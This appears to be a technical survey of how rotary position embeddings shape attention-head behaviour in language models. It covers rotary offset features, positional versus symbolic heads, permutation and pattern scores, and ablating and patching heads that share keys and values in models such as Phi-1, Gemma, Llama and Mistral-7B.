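Slow planes with unusually long vectors can also make a head's attention scores depend on distance. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) calculated each plane's contribution from a head's average query and average key. Many of these planes contributed less at every other distance in the context than at distance 0. He calls them rotary offset features, and they lower the scores of distant tokens regardless of what the tokens are.

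Two conditions follow from this definition. Let $p_{\max}$ be the context length. The plane must not complete a full turn within the context, or its contribution would return to its starting value:

$$\theta_t < \frac{2\pi}{p_{\max}}$$

The phase is also restricted. As distance grows, the contribution $\cos(\theta_t\Delta + \varphi_t)$ has to fall at first, so $\varphi_t$ lies between 0 and $\pi$. It returns to its starting value once the plane has turned by $2\pi - 2\varphi_t$, and this must not happen within the context. Therefore

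$$0 \le \varphi_t < \pi - \frac{p_{\max}\theta_t}{2}$$

Jonasson measures the angle in the opposite direction, so in his notation the second condition is a lower limit of $\pi + p_{\max}\theta_t/2$.

He tested both conditions on three models. In the table, a plane is large if the head's average key has a length above 6 in that plane.

| Model | Share of all planes within the frequency limit | Large planes | Large planes within the frequency limit | Large planes within the angle limit |
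|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 1,242 | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 | 92% | 66% |

If large planes were spread evenly over frequencies and angles, only about 10% would meet both conditions. The frequency limit alone would be weak evidence for Jonasson's explanation, because planes used to match content should also rotate slowly. The angle limit is more specific, since content matching gives no obvious reason for the average query and key to be at these angles.

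The frequency limit also fits measurements of Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma's context of 8,192 tokens, the limit is 0.00077 radians per token, and the bands of long vectors start below it, at about 0.0006. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bands start at about plane 40 of 64. This plane makes about 0.7 turns over 131,072 tokens with the model's rescaled frequencies, but would make 5.7 without the rescaling. The slow plane of the apostrophe head also meets both conditions, and its phase is 2.22 radians, below the limit of 2.30.

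Jonasson examined in detail one head of Phi-1 that attends mostly to the current token and the ones just before it. The plane with the longest vectors turns by 0.001 radians per token and contributes about −35 to the attention score at distance 0, before scaling. Removing this plane hardly changes the relative scores at distances up to 50, since it lowers them all by about the same amount. At longer distances, faster planes come back into phase and would produce new peaks, but the slow plane lowers them. Without it, the head would attend to some distant tokens.

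The same plane creates two attention sinks. In a text of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker at the start and the first line break have keys that make the plane's contribution positive. Someone looking only at the lengths would probably call this a content head, but it is mainly positional and attends to the two sinks by default.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

A head that attends at a fixed distance produces a diagonal stripe in a plot of its attention weights. Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant if its average attention at some distance is at least 0.1. They searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B using 500 long prompts cut to 6,000 tokens, and left out the first four positions to avoid attention sinks. All three models had slash-dominant heads at distances below 5. Some of these heads are beyond the early layers, such as one for distance 0 in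 layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B and one for distance 1 in layer 21.

The stripes also appeared in texts of random tokens, usually with more than half their original strength. This is good, easily collected evidence that the stripes don't depend on meaning.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the stripes to these heads' queries and keys varying little, which makes the score depend almost entirely on distance. They measured the variation by calculating the share of the total squared length of a head's queries or keys that lies along a single direction. For slash-dominant heads, this share averaged above 90% for queries, keys or both, depending on the model.

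If a head's keys are nearly constant, it can't prefer one token over another at the same distance, although its preferred distance may still depend on the query token. If only its queries are nearly constant, it can still attend more to some key tokens than to others, so it may be partly a content head.

Near-constant vectors alone don't identify slash-dominant heads, since most heads in Qwen3-8B have closely aligned queries and keys. To test the rotary planes' effect, Cheng and colleagues divided the planes into fast, middle and slow thirds, left six planes from one of the thirds unrotated, and recalculated the attention weights. The stripes weakened most when the six planes were fast and least when they were slow.

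The threshold of 0.1 is low, since a head can meet it while still putting 90% of its attention elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also report stripes at distances above 1,000, with average attention of around 0.001. Uniform attention over a 6,000-token text would give about 0.0004 at a distance of 1,000, so these heads favour that distance only slightly.

A head with little weight in fast planes may still have a positional attention pattern. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the causal mask alone can produce attention scores that depend on position, and that these scores tend to favour nearby tokens.

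### How many heads do the positional work

A model may do most of its positional processing in very few heads. Gu and colleagues trained six-layer models to classify the distance between two trigger words, then set the output of one head at a time to zero. In the model with RoPE, removing a single first-layer head lowered accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect, a result they call the single-head deposit pattern. Accuracy stayed close to its best when they restricted RoPE to one or two heads per layer, so this task doesn't need RoPE in more heads than that.

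The pattern did not appear when the same kind of model was trained to count trigger words, a task where position is irrelevant. It was also absent from the NoPE model on the distance task, but this is weak evidence because that model's accuracy was only 3.5%, compared with 92.6% for RoPE, so removing a head could hardly lower it.

Gu and colleagues argue that the concentration is inherent to RoPE. In their theoretical analysis, a head with a small initial advantage receives a larger learning signal, and the advantage grows as the signal passes back to earlier layers. When they added position vectors to the input of a RoPE model, the work spread across several heads in the first layer, but the concentration reappeared in deeper layers.

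These are small models trained on a single artificial task. Gemma 7B's first layer looks roughly similar, with two of its 16 heads standing out, but slash-dominant heads also appear in later layers, so large language models don't confine positional attention to one early head. If a circuit seems to lack a positional component, researchers should check every head's use of fast planes before concluding that position plays no role.

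### Large values and information from the context

If slow planes carry content, disturbing their largest values should mainly harm tasks that depend on the text in the prompt. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. They call a query or key dimension massive if its overall size across a text is more than five times the average for its head. Such dimensions appear at similar places in many heads. They don't appear in the value vectors, or in GPT-2 or OPT, which don't use RoPE.

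They replaced these values with an average while the model read the prompt. As a control, they replaced the smallest values instead. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Unchanged | Smallest values replaced | Massive values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a 6-digit key in a short prompt | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 77.4 | 4.0 |
| Classify film reviews (IMDB) | 95.4 | 95.4 | 11.0 |
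| Recall facts about cities | 99.4 | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Recall facts about sports | 95.0 | 94.5 | 74.5 |

The large difference between the tasks was similar in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, but it doesn't establish that the massive values match content. The control is weak because replacing the smallest values is a much smaller change than replacing the largest. The 11% accuracy on film reviews is also far below what guessing between positive and negative would give, which suggests that the model no longer answered properly. Since large slow planes hold attention sinks and suppress distant tokens, the replacement may also have disrupted those functions.

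### Checking the inference

Recomputing a head's attention with a plane changed helps to separate the possible explanations for its long vectors. Leaving the plane unrotated, as Cheng and colleagues did, fixes its contribution at the value for distance 0. Removing the plane sets its contribution to zero. The expected results follow from the score formula:

| Role of the plane | Effect of leaving it unrotated | Effect of removing it |
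|---|---|---|
| Adds nearly the same amount to every score | almost none | almost none |
| Selects a short, fixed distance | stripe weakens | stripe weakens |
| Suppresses distant tokens | attention to distant tokens rises | attention to distant tokens rises |
| Matches content | little at moderate distances | matching weakens |
| Holds a sink | little at moderate distances | attention to the sink falls |

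Previous-token heads usually combine several fast planes, so changing only one may have little effect. Changing a whole band is safer. The texts also have to be long enough. In Jonasson's Phi-1 head, the largest plane would appear to do nothing in a test on 50 tokens.

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse because a sink also depends on what a token is. But a head that defaults to the first token isn't retrieving information from it. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* describes sinks as placeholders that let a head avoid mixing information between tokens when no mixing is needed. To tell the two apart, an analyst can exclude the sinks and measure how much the plane's contribution still varies between the remaining keys at similar distances. For the slow plane of the apostrophe head, almost no variation would remain. Excluding only the first few tokens can miss some sinks, such as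 the one at position 204 in the Phi-1 head.

In grouped models, key lengths belong to the KV head, so a plot of key lengths for the 32 query heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B shows each row four times. If one head in a group needs long keys in the fast planes to find the previous token, the other three will also look positional, even if their queries are close to zero in those planes. Repeated keys also inflate counts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite shares one rotary key among 16 query heads, so its 640 large planes in Jonasson's data are only 40 distinct ones.

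Multiplying each head's query length by the shared key length restores the difference between heads. The product is also safer in models without shared keys, because changes to the weights that leave all scores the same can change either length but not their product.

Even with these corrections, frequency use is indirect evidence of a head's role. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* examines the division between positional and content heads more closely, and permutation scores for each frequency can test that division directly.

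## Testing a head's role by rearranging the tokens

A head that puts most of its attention on the third name in a list may do so because that name is third or because of which name it is. Swapping the third and tenth names separates the two explanations. A positional head keeps attending to the third place, while a content head follows the name to the tenth. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea with two definitions, a theorem and a pair of scores, and they call content heads symbolic. The conference version appeared in 2026 as *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*.

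### Positional and symbolic behaviour

Take a query at position $i$, and let $s(k,j)$ be the score it would give if the vector $x_k$ stood at position $j$. For a RoPE head,

$$s(k,j) = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, W_K x_k}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The head's actual scores are $s(j,j)$, and the other values describe rearrangements. For all earlier positions $j$ and $k$, the head acts

- positionally on this input if $s(k,j) = s(j,j)$, so the score at a position doesn't depend on which vector stands there;
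- symbolically on this input if $s(j,k) = s(j,j)$, so a vector keeps its score wherever it stands.

Both definitions leave out the query's own token. A NoPE head acts symbolically on every input because its scores don't depend on position. A head acts positionally on any input where all its keys are the same, and the slash-dominant heads that Cheng and colleagues studied have keys that are nearly the same.

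A RoPE head can be exactly positional, but on a long input it can't be exactly symbolic unless its scores are all zero. Its score for a fixed key is a sum of cosines with different frequencies, and this sum stays constant over many positions only if every amplitude is zero. Content heads in RoPE models are therefore only approximately symbolic.

Under these definitions, heads that share keys can still have different roles. Suppose a group's keys have the same component in one rotary plane for every token, but their component in another plane varies by token. A query head that uses only the first plane is positional, while one that uses only the second is not.

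### The exclusion theorem

If a head is both positional and symbolic on an input, all its scores for earlier tokens are equal, so it spreads its attention evenly over them. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version for heads that only come close to both. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average of $(s(k,j)-s(j,j))^2$ over all pairs of earlier positions, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the average of $(s(j,k)-s(j,j))^2$. Then the variance of the head's actual scores satisfies

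$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

The proof compares the scores of two random tokens, $s(j,j)$ and $s(k,k)$, in two steps. Replacing the vector at position $j$ with token $k$'s vector gives $s(k,j)$, and moving that vector to position $k$ gives $s(k,k)$. The first step changes the score little if the head is nearly positional, and the second changes it little if the head is nearly symbolic. The variance is half the average squared difference between two random scores, so the inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ gives the bound.

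In long texts, a small bound does not guarantee that attention is spread evenly. Suppose a purely symbolic head gives one token a score of 10 and 1,000 others a score of 0. The variance is only 0.1 and $D_{\text{pos}}$ only 0.2, but the head puts 96% of its attention on the one token. Averaging over all pairs hides the few rearrangements that matter, so a practical score has to give more weight to swaps that involve tokens with a lot of attention.

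### Computing the scores

Urrutia and colleagues compute the scores from attention weights in four steps:

1. Divide the text into blocks, such as one sentence each, and average the attention that the last token pays to each block.
2. Swap two blocks and compute the averages again. If the blocks differ in length, their boundaries move with them.
3. Compare the two blocks' averages before the swap, $(d_1, d_2)$, with the averages at the same two places afterwards, $(d_1', d_2')$. The positional score is the cosine similarity between $(d_1', d_2')$ and $(d_1, d_2)$. The symbolic score is the cosine similarity between $(d_1', d_2')$ and the reversed pair $(d_2, d_1)$.
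4. Average over many swaps, with larger weights for swaps between blocks whose attention differs more. A temperature parameter controls how much larger.

Suppose two blocks have average weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and after the swap the same places have 0.7 and 0.3. The positional score is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.7^2+0.3^2}\,\sqrt{0.8^2+0.2^2}} = \frac{0.62}{0.628} = 0.99$$

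The numerator of the symbolic score becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, which gives a score of 0.61. The table compares this head with others.

| Head | Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely positional | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Mostly positional | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Position and content count equally | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
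| Purely symbolic | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Even attention | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention weights are never negative, so these cosines can't be negative either. Suppose a head puts all its weight on one of the two blocks before the swap, and its weights afterward point in a random direction between the two axes. Each score would then average $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so a symbolic score of 0.6 is no evidence that a head responds to content.

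Two high scores are also ambiguous, because both even and mixed heads can produce them. The head in the third row of the table scores 0.86 on both but attends unevenly before the swap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to raw scores and not to cosines of averaged weights. Plotting the attention weights is the easiest way to tell a mixed head from an even one.

Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on how much total attention the blocks receive. Weights of 0.0008 and 0.0002 give the same scores as 0.8 and 0.2, so a head with nearly all its attention on an attention sink outside the blocks can still look strongly positional or symbolic. Reporting the total attention on the swapped blocks next to the scores helps identify such cases.

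### Results on Gemma 2 and other models

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 26 layers and 8 query heads per layer. Each prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, in sentences like "Alice likes the color Red", and ended with a question about one of the people. The researchers treated each sentence as a block, swapped blocks at nine evenly spaced places in the list, and asked about the person at each place in turn.

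Heads in early layers had high positional scores, and heads in late layers tended to be symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads. Much of this correlation comes from how the scores are calculated, because when a head's weights after a swap move from the original arrangement towards the reversed one, one cosine falls as the other rises. Urrutia and colleagues nevertheless take the correlation as strong support for the exclusion theorem.

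The balance between symbolic and positional behaviour also depended on which person in the list the question was about. Symbolic behaviour predominated for the first person and gradually gave way to positional behaviour for later people. The model's weights were the same throughout, so these labels describe a head's behaviour on a particular input. A list of "the symbolic heads of Gemma 2" would need to state the prompts used and which list positions the questions were about.

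They then treated each rotary plane as a small head, applying the softmax to that plane's contribution alone. This extends the norm measurements in Gemma 7B, which measure how strongly a head uses a plane, by testing what the plane does. Slow planes were symbolic, somewhat faster ones were positional, and the fastest often scored high on both.

"Faster" is relative here. In the first head of layer 12, the paper's example of a positional plane is number 83 of 128, counting from 0, which turns by about 0.0026 radians per token. At roughly six tokens per sentence, the list of 256 people is about 1,500 tokens long, so this plane makes a little over half a turn across it. It turns much too slowly to pick out a previous token but is well suited to finding a region of the list. With 64 people, the paper's example for the same head is plane 65, which also makes about half a turn over the shorter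 list. These two examples suggest, but can't establish, that a plane's role depends on how far it turns within the text.

The fastest planes are harder to interpret. Urrutia and colleagues attribute the two high scores to even attention, and their plots show that the layer 12 head does attend evenly. In other heads, averaging over blocks could also produce high scores. The fastest plane nearly completes a turn within one six-token sentence, so block averages would mostly hide a strong preference for particular positions.

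The layer 12 head as a whole scored fairly high on both the symbolic and positional measures. Most of its norm is in the slowest planes, which explains the symbolic score, and some is in intermediate planes, which explains the positional score. It is a mixed head, so calling it just symbolic or just positional would leave out part of what it does.

Similar analyses of Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen2 (0.5B and 1.5B) also found mostly symbolic behaviour when the question concerned the first person. All five models share KV heads, according to their published configurations, and this sharing affects the scores per plane. On an input with three or more earlier tokens, a head with a non-zero query is exactly positional in a rotating plane only if all those tokens' keys coincide in that plane. Because the heads in a group share these keys, every head in the group is then positional there too. Whether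 a plane is positional is therefore largely a property of the KV head, as key length is.

### Tasks that need one kind of head

To test whether the two kinds of behaviour are suited to different problems, Urrutia and colleagues designed three small tasks for a one-layer model with one head:

- In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number, and the answer is the symbol at that position.
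- In the retrieval task, the input is a list of symbol–number pairs followed by one of the symbols, and the answer is the pair containing that symbol.
- The partial induction task is the same, but the symbol occurs more than once and the answer is its last occurrence.

A symbolic head can't solve the index task, because rearranging the list doesn't change its output but does change the answer. A positional head with a single rotary plane can solve it by having all its keys point in one direction and rotating the query to line up with the key at the requested position. If the requested position is $p$, the score at position $j$ is $\cos(\theta(p-j))$. The score peaks only at $p$ if the plane turns less than once over the list.

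In a retrieval task, if a positional head finds the right pair and we swap that pair with another, the head still attends to the old position and copies the wrong answer. A head without position encoding (NoPE) solves the task by matching symbols. The result that positional heads fail at retrieval assumes that the head simply copies what it attends to most. Urrutia and colleagues give an artificial counterexample in which a feed-forward network recovers the answer from the averaged values, so a model can have a positional attention pattern and still retrieve by content.

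Partial induction requires information about both the symbol and its position. The solution uses an unrotated plane to match the symbol and a slowly rotating plane to add a small bonus for recent positions. The bonus favours the more recent of two copies of the right symbol but is too small to make a wrong symbol win. Mixed heads can therefore be the correct solution to a task, rather than heads that have not finished specialising.

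They also trained one-layer models with a single rotary plane on lists of 32 tokens. The plane's frequency ranged from zero to one full turn over the sequence. Models with low frequencies failed the index task, and models with higher ones failed retrieval. Models with one plane also failed partial induction, but models with one unrotated plane and a second that didn't rotate too fast succeeded. This shows that the available frequencies affect what a head can learn, though it doesn't test the role of any head in a large model.

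Accuracy was worst in the middle of the list when the frequency was too low for the index task. A slow plane gives a broad peak of attention, so a target in the middle loses attention to neighbours on both sides, while a target at the end has neighbours on only one side. When the frequency was too high for retrieval, accuracy was best in the middle. Urrutia and colleagues compare the low-frequency pattern to "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. This may explain little of the effect in large models, because a head with 64 or 128 planes can combine slow and fast ones.

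### How the roles develop in training

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, tracked the scores during training. They used the design of GPT-J, an open rotary model, but trained a small version from scratch with 12 layers and one head per layer, so no heads share keys.

The model learned two tasks that require following a chain through a sequence of 17 tokens. In the number task, the links depend on distance. The last token gives the number of places to go back, and if there is another number there, the model has to continue from it, for up to four hops, until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, the links depend on content. Each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter of one pair matches the first letter of the next pair to visit.

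At the start of training, random weights produced nearly even attention, and both scores were high. Accuracy reached its maximum once the heads had become pure, meaning one score was high and the other low. The number task required positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task required only symbolic ones. In the number task, a typical positional head copied the letter from the indicated place, and later symbolic heads kept the answer at the last token. Positional heads could in principle have done this last step, so the use of symbolic heads there was a result of training rather than a requirement of the task.

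The frequencies fit these roles. In the number task, the planes used by each of the first four layers turned by an average of 0.87 to 1 radian per token, while those used by the last seven layers averaged about 0.005. In the letter task, the average was below 0.012 in every layer except the first. Finding an exact offset within 17 tokens evidently requires much faster planes than finding a region in a long list. Gu and colleagues found that a single early head did nearly all the positional computation in their distance task, but a chain of four hops needs several positional steps in sequence.

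In the number task, the model learned one-hop problems first and longer chains later, as more positional heads appeared. In the letter task, it learned all chain lengths almost at once, when the last required symbolic head appeared in the final layer.

Purity partly measures how sharp attention is. A perfectly positional head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 still has a symbolic score of 0.47. For that score to fall below 0.1, one token must receive about 20 times the weight of the other. The emergence of pure heads may therefore partly reflect sharper attention in heads that already had those roles.

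### Longer sequences

Urrutia and colleagues also tested the trained models on longer sequences. They added irrelevant tokens before the part that contained the answer, so the distance from the last token to the answer did not grow. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length, while the number model barely generalised.

To explain this, they calculated how far the highest score can exceed the second highest in simple one-plane heads. They call the largest such gap for inputs of length $n$ the discrepancy. With queries and keys of length 1 and an alphabet of $m$ letters, the upper limits are

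$$\min\left(1-\cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right) \text{ for indexing}, \qquad 1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{m} - n\theta\right) \text{ for retrieval}$$

The first limit shrinks because a rotating plane eventually returns close to any earlier angle, so some distant token scores almost as high as the right one. With frequencies taken from the second or third layer of the trained models, the two limits fall from 0.07 and 0.26 at 17 tokens to 0.002 and 0.13 at 100 tokens.

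This agrees with the results up to about 100 tokens, the range that Urrutia and colleagues plot. If the formula is extended beyond that range, the retrieval limit reaches zero at about 290 tokens, but the trained letter model still works well at that length. The real model has more planes and layers than the simple head, so the formula explains why positional mechanisms are more fragile but can't predict where a symbolic one fails.

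The final experiment tested three commercial models on one-hop versions of both tasks, with reasoning switched off. The table shows percentage accuracy, first on the number task and then on the letter task.

| Sequence length | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87 / 98 | 56 / 95 | 34 / 89 |
| 32 | 45 / 99 | 23 / 96 | 15 / 88 |
| 100 | 8 / 85 | 7 / 66 | 6 / 86 |
| 300 | 6 / 40 | 4 / 50 | 5 / 80 |

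The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about attention heads. Urrutia and colleagues measured only these models' answers, not their attention. They also kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16 and set no such requirement for the number task, which favoured the expected result. Counting back 60 places without intermediate steps is also difficult, possibly for reasons unrelated to RoPE.

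### Moving vectors or moving words

An analyst can rearrange either the vectors that enter one layer or the words of the prompt. The definitions, the theorem and the score formula in the 2025 paper all concern vectors, but the paper's description of the Gemma experiment refers to alternative inputs with the sentences in a different order. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose which to rearrange, because the two versions can produce opposite results.

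Suppose an early layer marks the first sentence of a list by writing a "first" signal into the residual stream, which the causal mask makes possible even without position vectors. A later head attends to whichever sentence has this signal. If we rearrange the residual stream vectors at the later head's layer, the signal moves with them and so does the head's attention, so the head looks symbolic. If we reorder the sentences in the prompt instead, the early layer marks the new first sentence and the head still attends to the first place, so it looks positional.

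In the first layer, moving the tokens and moving the vectors give the same result because each vector there depends only on its token. If the scores come from moving vectors, late heads may appear symbolic partly because earlier layers have already turned position into content.

When moving words changes a head's attention, the change may come from earlier layers, and the query at the last token can change as well. It helps to run both versions of the test, one that moves the words and one that moves the vectors. If a head follows the vectors but not the words, it probably reads positional information from the residual stream.

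Induction heads show why the blocks should be longer than one token. *Positional kernels of attention heads* notes that what such a head reads at a position could be the identity of the preceding token. Swapping single words breaks the match by giving them new predecessors, while swapping whole phrases breaks it only at the phrase boundaries.

### Comparison with pattern scores

An older and simpler approach is to guess where a head should attend and measure how much of its attention goes there. For a previous-token head, the measure is its average attention weight on the preceding token. For an induction head, analysts usually repeat a random sequence and measure the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy.

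*The self hating attention head* gives a general form of this score, used there to scan all heads of a GPT-2 model for one that links words of the same category. A mask $M$ contains 1 wherever the hypothesis expects attention and 0 elsewhere. With $A$ for the attention weights and $Q$ for the set of queries,

$$L = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} -\log \sum_k M_{qk} A_{qk}$$

A lower score means that the head's attention better matches the expected places. A query with 90% of its attention in those places adds 0.1 to the sum, while one with 0.1% adds 6.9, so a few queries that attend elsewhere can dominate the average. Head 5 in layer 1 had a uniquely low score.

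Pattern scores work better for previous-token heads. In the list of names and colours, such a head attends from the last token to the word just before it, and no swap moves that word. Its permutation scores would therefore come only from the tiny attention weights left over for the list. A pattern score also measures the amount of attention directly, so a head with 99% of its attention on an attention sink can't score well by accident.

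A head may earn a high pattern score through a different mechanism from the one being tested for. When a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats, an induction head's target is always 49 tokens back, so a purely positional head that prefers that distance would score just as well. Repeating sequences of several different lengths exposes such a head. Swapping two phrases in the first copy also works, because an induction head, unlike a positional one, follows a phrase to its new position.

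Permutation scores are more useful when there is no specific guess about what a head does, or when a head clearly attends to one item in a list but the reason is unknown. A third method can help choose which heads to examine. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average a head's attention between each pair of token types over a large body of text, then measure how far the head's output in a given context departs from what the average predicts. The heads that depart most include known in-context learning heads, as well as positional and content-tracking heads. Ranking heads by this departure finds those that depend on context, and a permutation test can then show whether they depend on position or content.

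All of these methods except the last measure only where a head attends. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* shows how much this can miss. In Qwen3-8B, removing the 50 heads that contributed most to the answer's logits lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct text, from 0.401 to 0. Removing the top 50 heads from the best attention-based ranking lowered it only to 0.292. On Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1, the better ranking depended on the benchmark. A permutation score can establish why a head attends to a token, but testing whether the model uses the head's output requires an intervention.

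## Ablating and patching heads that share keys and values

Analysts test whether a model uses a head by changing one of the head's activations and measuring how the output changes. Ablation removes the activation, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and patching replaces it with the activation from another prompt. In GPT-2, changing any activation of head 7 affects no other head in that layer, but in a grouped model, changing the keys or values that head 7 uses also changes every other head in its group.

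### Which heads an intervention changes

The table shows the direct effects within one layer. Heads in later layers may respond in every case.

| Activation changed | Attention changes in | Output changes in |
|---|---|---|
| Query of one head | that head | that head |
| Key of one token | every head in the group | every head in the group |
| Value of one token | no head | every head in the group that attends to the token |
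| Attention weights of one head | that head | that head |
| Output of one head | no head | that head |

Patching one head's query tests how that query directs attention, because the shared keys and values stay unchanged. In the pronoun circuit of Qwen3-1.7B, comparing query patches with key and value patches showed that the relevant information was on the shared key-value side.

Patching a key changes the scores of all heads in the group at every later position, including heads that previously gave the token almost no weight. Setting a key to zero affects the same heads and positions. It doesn't prevent attention to the token, because a zero key gives a score of 0, not a weight of 0. In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, ordinary tokens score between 0 and −12. Zeroing the key of a token that scores −6 would multiply its weight relative to the other tokens by about 400. Preventing attention to a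 token requires masking it, which sets its score to minus infinity.

Values are also shared, but a value patch reaches each head only in proportion to its attention. If the value of token $j$ changes by $\Delta v_j$, the layer's output at position $i$ changes by

$$\Delta o_i = \Big(\sum_{h} a_{ij}^h\, W_O^h\Big)\, \Delta v_j$$

where the sum runs over the heads in the group. If only one of four heads attends to the token, the patch is nearly specific to that head.

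Each query head has its own attention weights and output, so these are the safest places to intervene when studying a single head. Patching the output can't show whether an effect comes from where the head attends or from the values it reads there. Patching only the attention weights tests the first possibility.

### An example with one shared key

Suppose three tokens have the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and two heads share them. Head A has the query (2, 0) and head B has the query (0, 2). Without scaling or rotation, A's scores are 4, 0 and 2, so it puts 0.87 of its attention on token 1. B's scores are 0, 4 and 2, so it puts 0.87 on token 2.

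An analyst who wants to know what A contributes by attending to token 1 might replace that token's key with (0, 4).

| Head and key of token 1 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original key (2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| B, original key (2, 0) | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| A, key (0, 4) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| B, key (0, 4) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| A, key (0, 0) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
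| B, key (0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

The patch moves A's attention away from token 1 as intended, but it also moves B's attention to token 1, with a weight of 0.98. Any change in the model's answer could come from either head. The two effects could also cancel, and the analyst would then wrongly conclude that A doesn't matter.

Setting the key to (0, 0) changes A in exactly the same way but leaves B unchanged, because the change in the key, (−2, 0), is perpendicular to B's query. In a real model, the change would have to be perpendicular to the other heads' queries at every later position. That is rarely possible in a long text, so it is better to compute A's new attention weights and apply them to A only.

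Running both versions is useful because the key patch changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of the changes in its heads. An analyst can therefore apply the new attention weights to one head at a time to see which head accounts for the result. The effects on the final logits may not add up, because later layers are nonlinear.

### Patching a whole group in Mistral-7B

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, found a case where patching single heads missed part of a circuit. They gave Mistral-7B small logic problems. In one, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A is true, B is false, D is true, and the model has to give the truth value of C. The correct answer starts with "A", the fact that proves C. With six worked examples in the prompt, the model correctly answered 70% of questions about the "or" rule and 96% of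 questions about the other rule.

For each problem, they made a second prompt that asks about E instead, so that the answer starts with "D". They then ran the first prompt with activations patched in from the second. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model preferred "D" as strongly as it does on the second prompt. Most experiments used 60 samples.

Patching one head at a time highlighted 11 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. Mistral-7B has 32 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, so Hong and colleagues also patched the four query heads that share each KV head together. This revealed another group with a high score, heads 24 to 27 of layer 9. Heads 25 and 26 had only slightly positive scores on their own. Both attend from the letter in the question to the end of the rule that proves it, and Hong and colleagues added them to the circuit.

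They suggest that the other heads in a group may do similar work and "overwhelm the patched head". This is plausible, but the group result alone doesn't establish it. If each of four heads shifted the score by 0.05, patching all of them would give about 0.2 even if none masked another. The sum of the single-head scores is therefore the right baseline for the group score. A second control would be to patch four heads from different groups in the same layer, to check whether the redundancy depends on the shared keys and values.

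Patching keys gave separate evidence for the same group. Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules and patched keys in the rules section, one KV head at a time. The average loss on the original prompts was 0.463. It rose most when they patched KV head 2 of layer 12, KV head 6 of layer 14 or KV head 6 of layer 9, which query heads 24 to 27 of that layer use. Patching KV head 5 of layer 15 also had an effect, although its four query heads had not stood out before. Those heads also locate the rule, but less accurately.

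Patching a shared key can't identify which query head is responsible. Hong and colleagues swapped the truth values of A and B and patched keys in the facts section. Only KV head 3 of layer 16, which four query heads share, had a high score (0.34). Patching queries at the last token was more specific, giving a score of about 0.28 for query head 8 of layer 19.

Their results for Gemma 2 9B, which has two query heads per KV head, show how easily attribution can go wrong. They attribute an effect of KV head 3 in layer 25 to query head 6, but when they patched head outputs, they identified query head 7 in that layer. Both query heads use the same keys, so the key result is consistent with either one.

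Finally, they tested the whole Mistral circuit by running the second prompt while keeping every head outside the circuit at its activation from the first prompt. The table shows the resulting preference for the correct answer as a share of the normal preference, so −1 means the model still gives the first prompt's answer.

| Heads free to respond | Share of normal preference |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
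| Whole circuit | 0.98 |
| Circuit without the heads that locate the rule | −1.02 |
| Circuit without the heads that move this information to the last token | −0.99 |
| Circuit without the heads that process the facts | −0.25 |
| Circuit without the heads that choose the answer | −0.89 |

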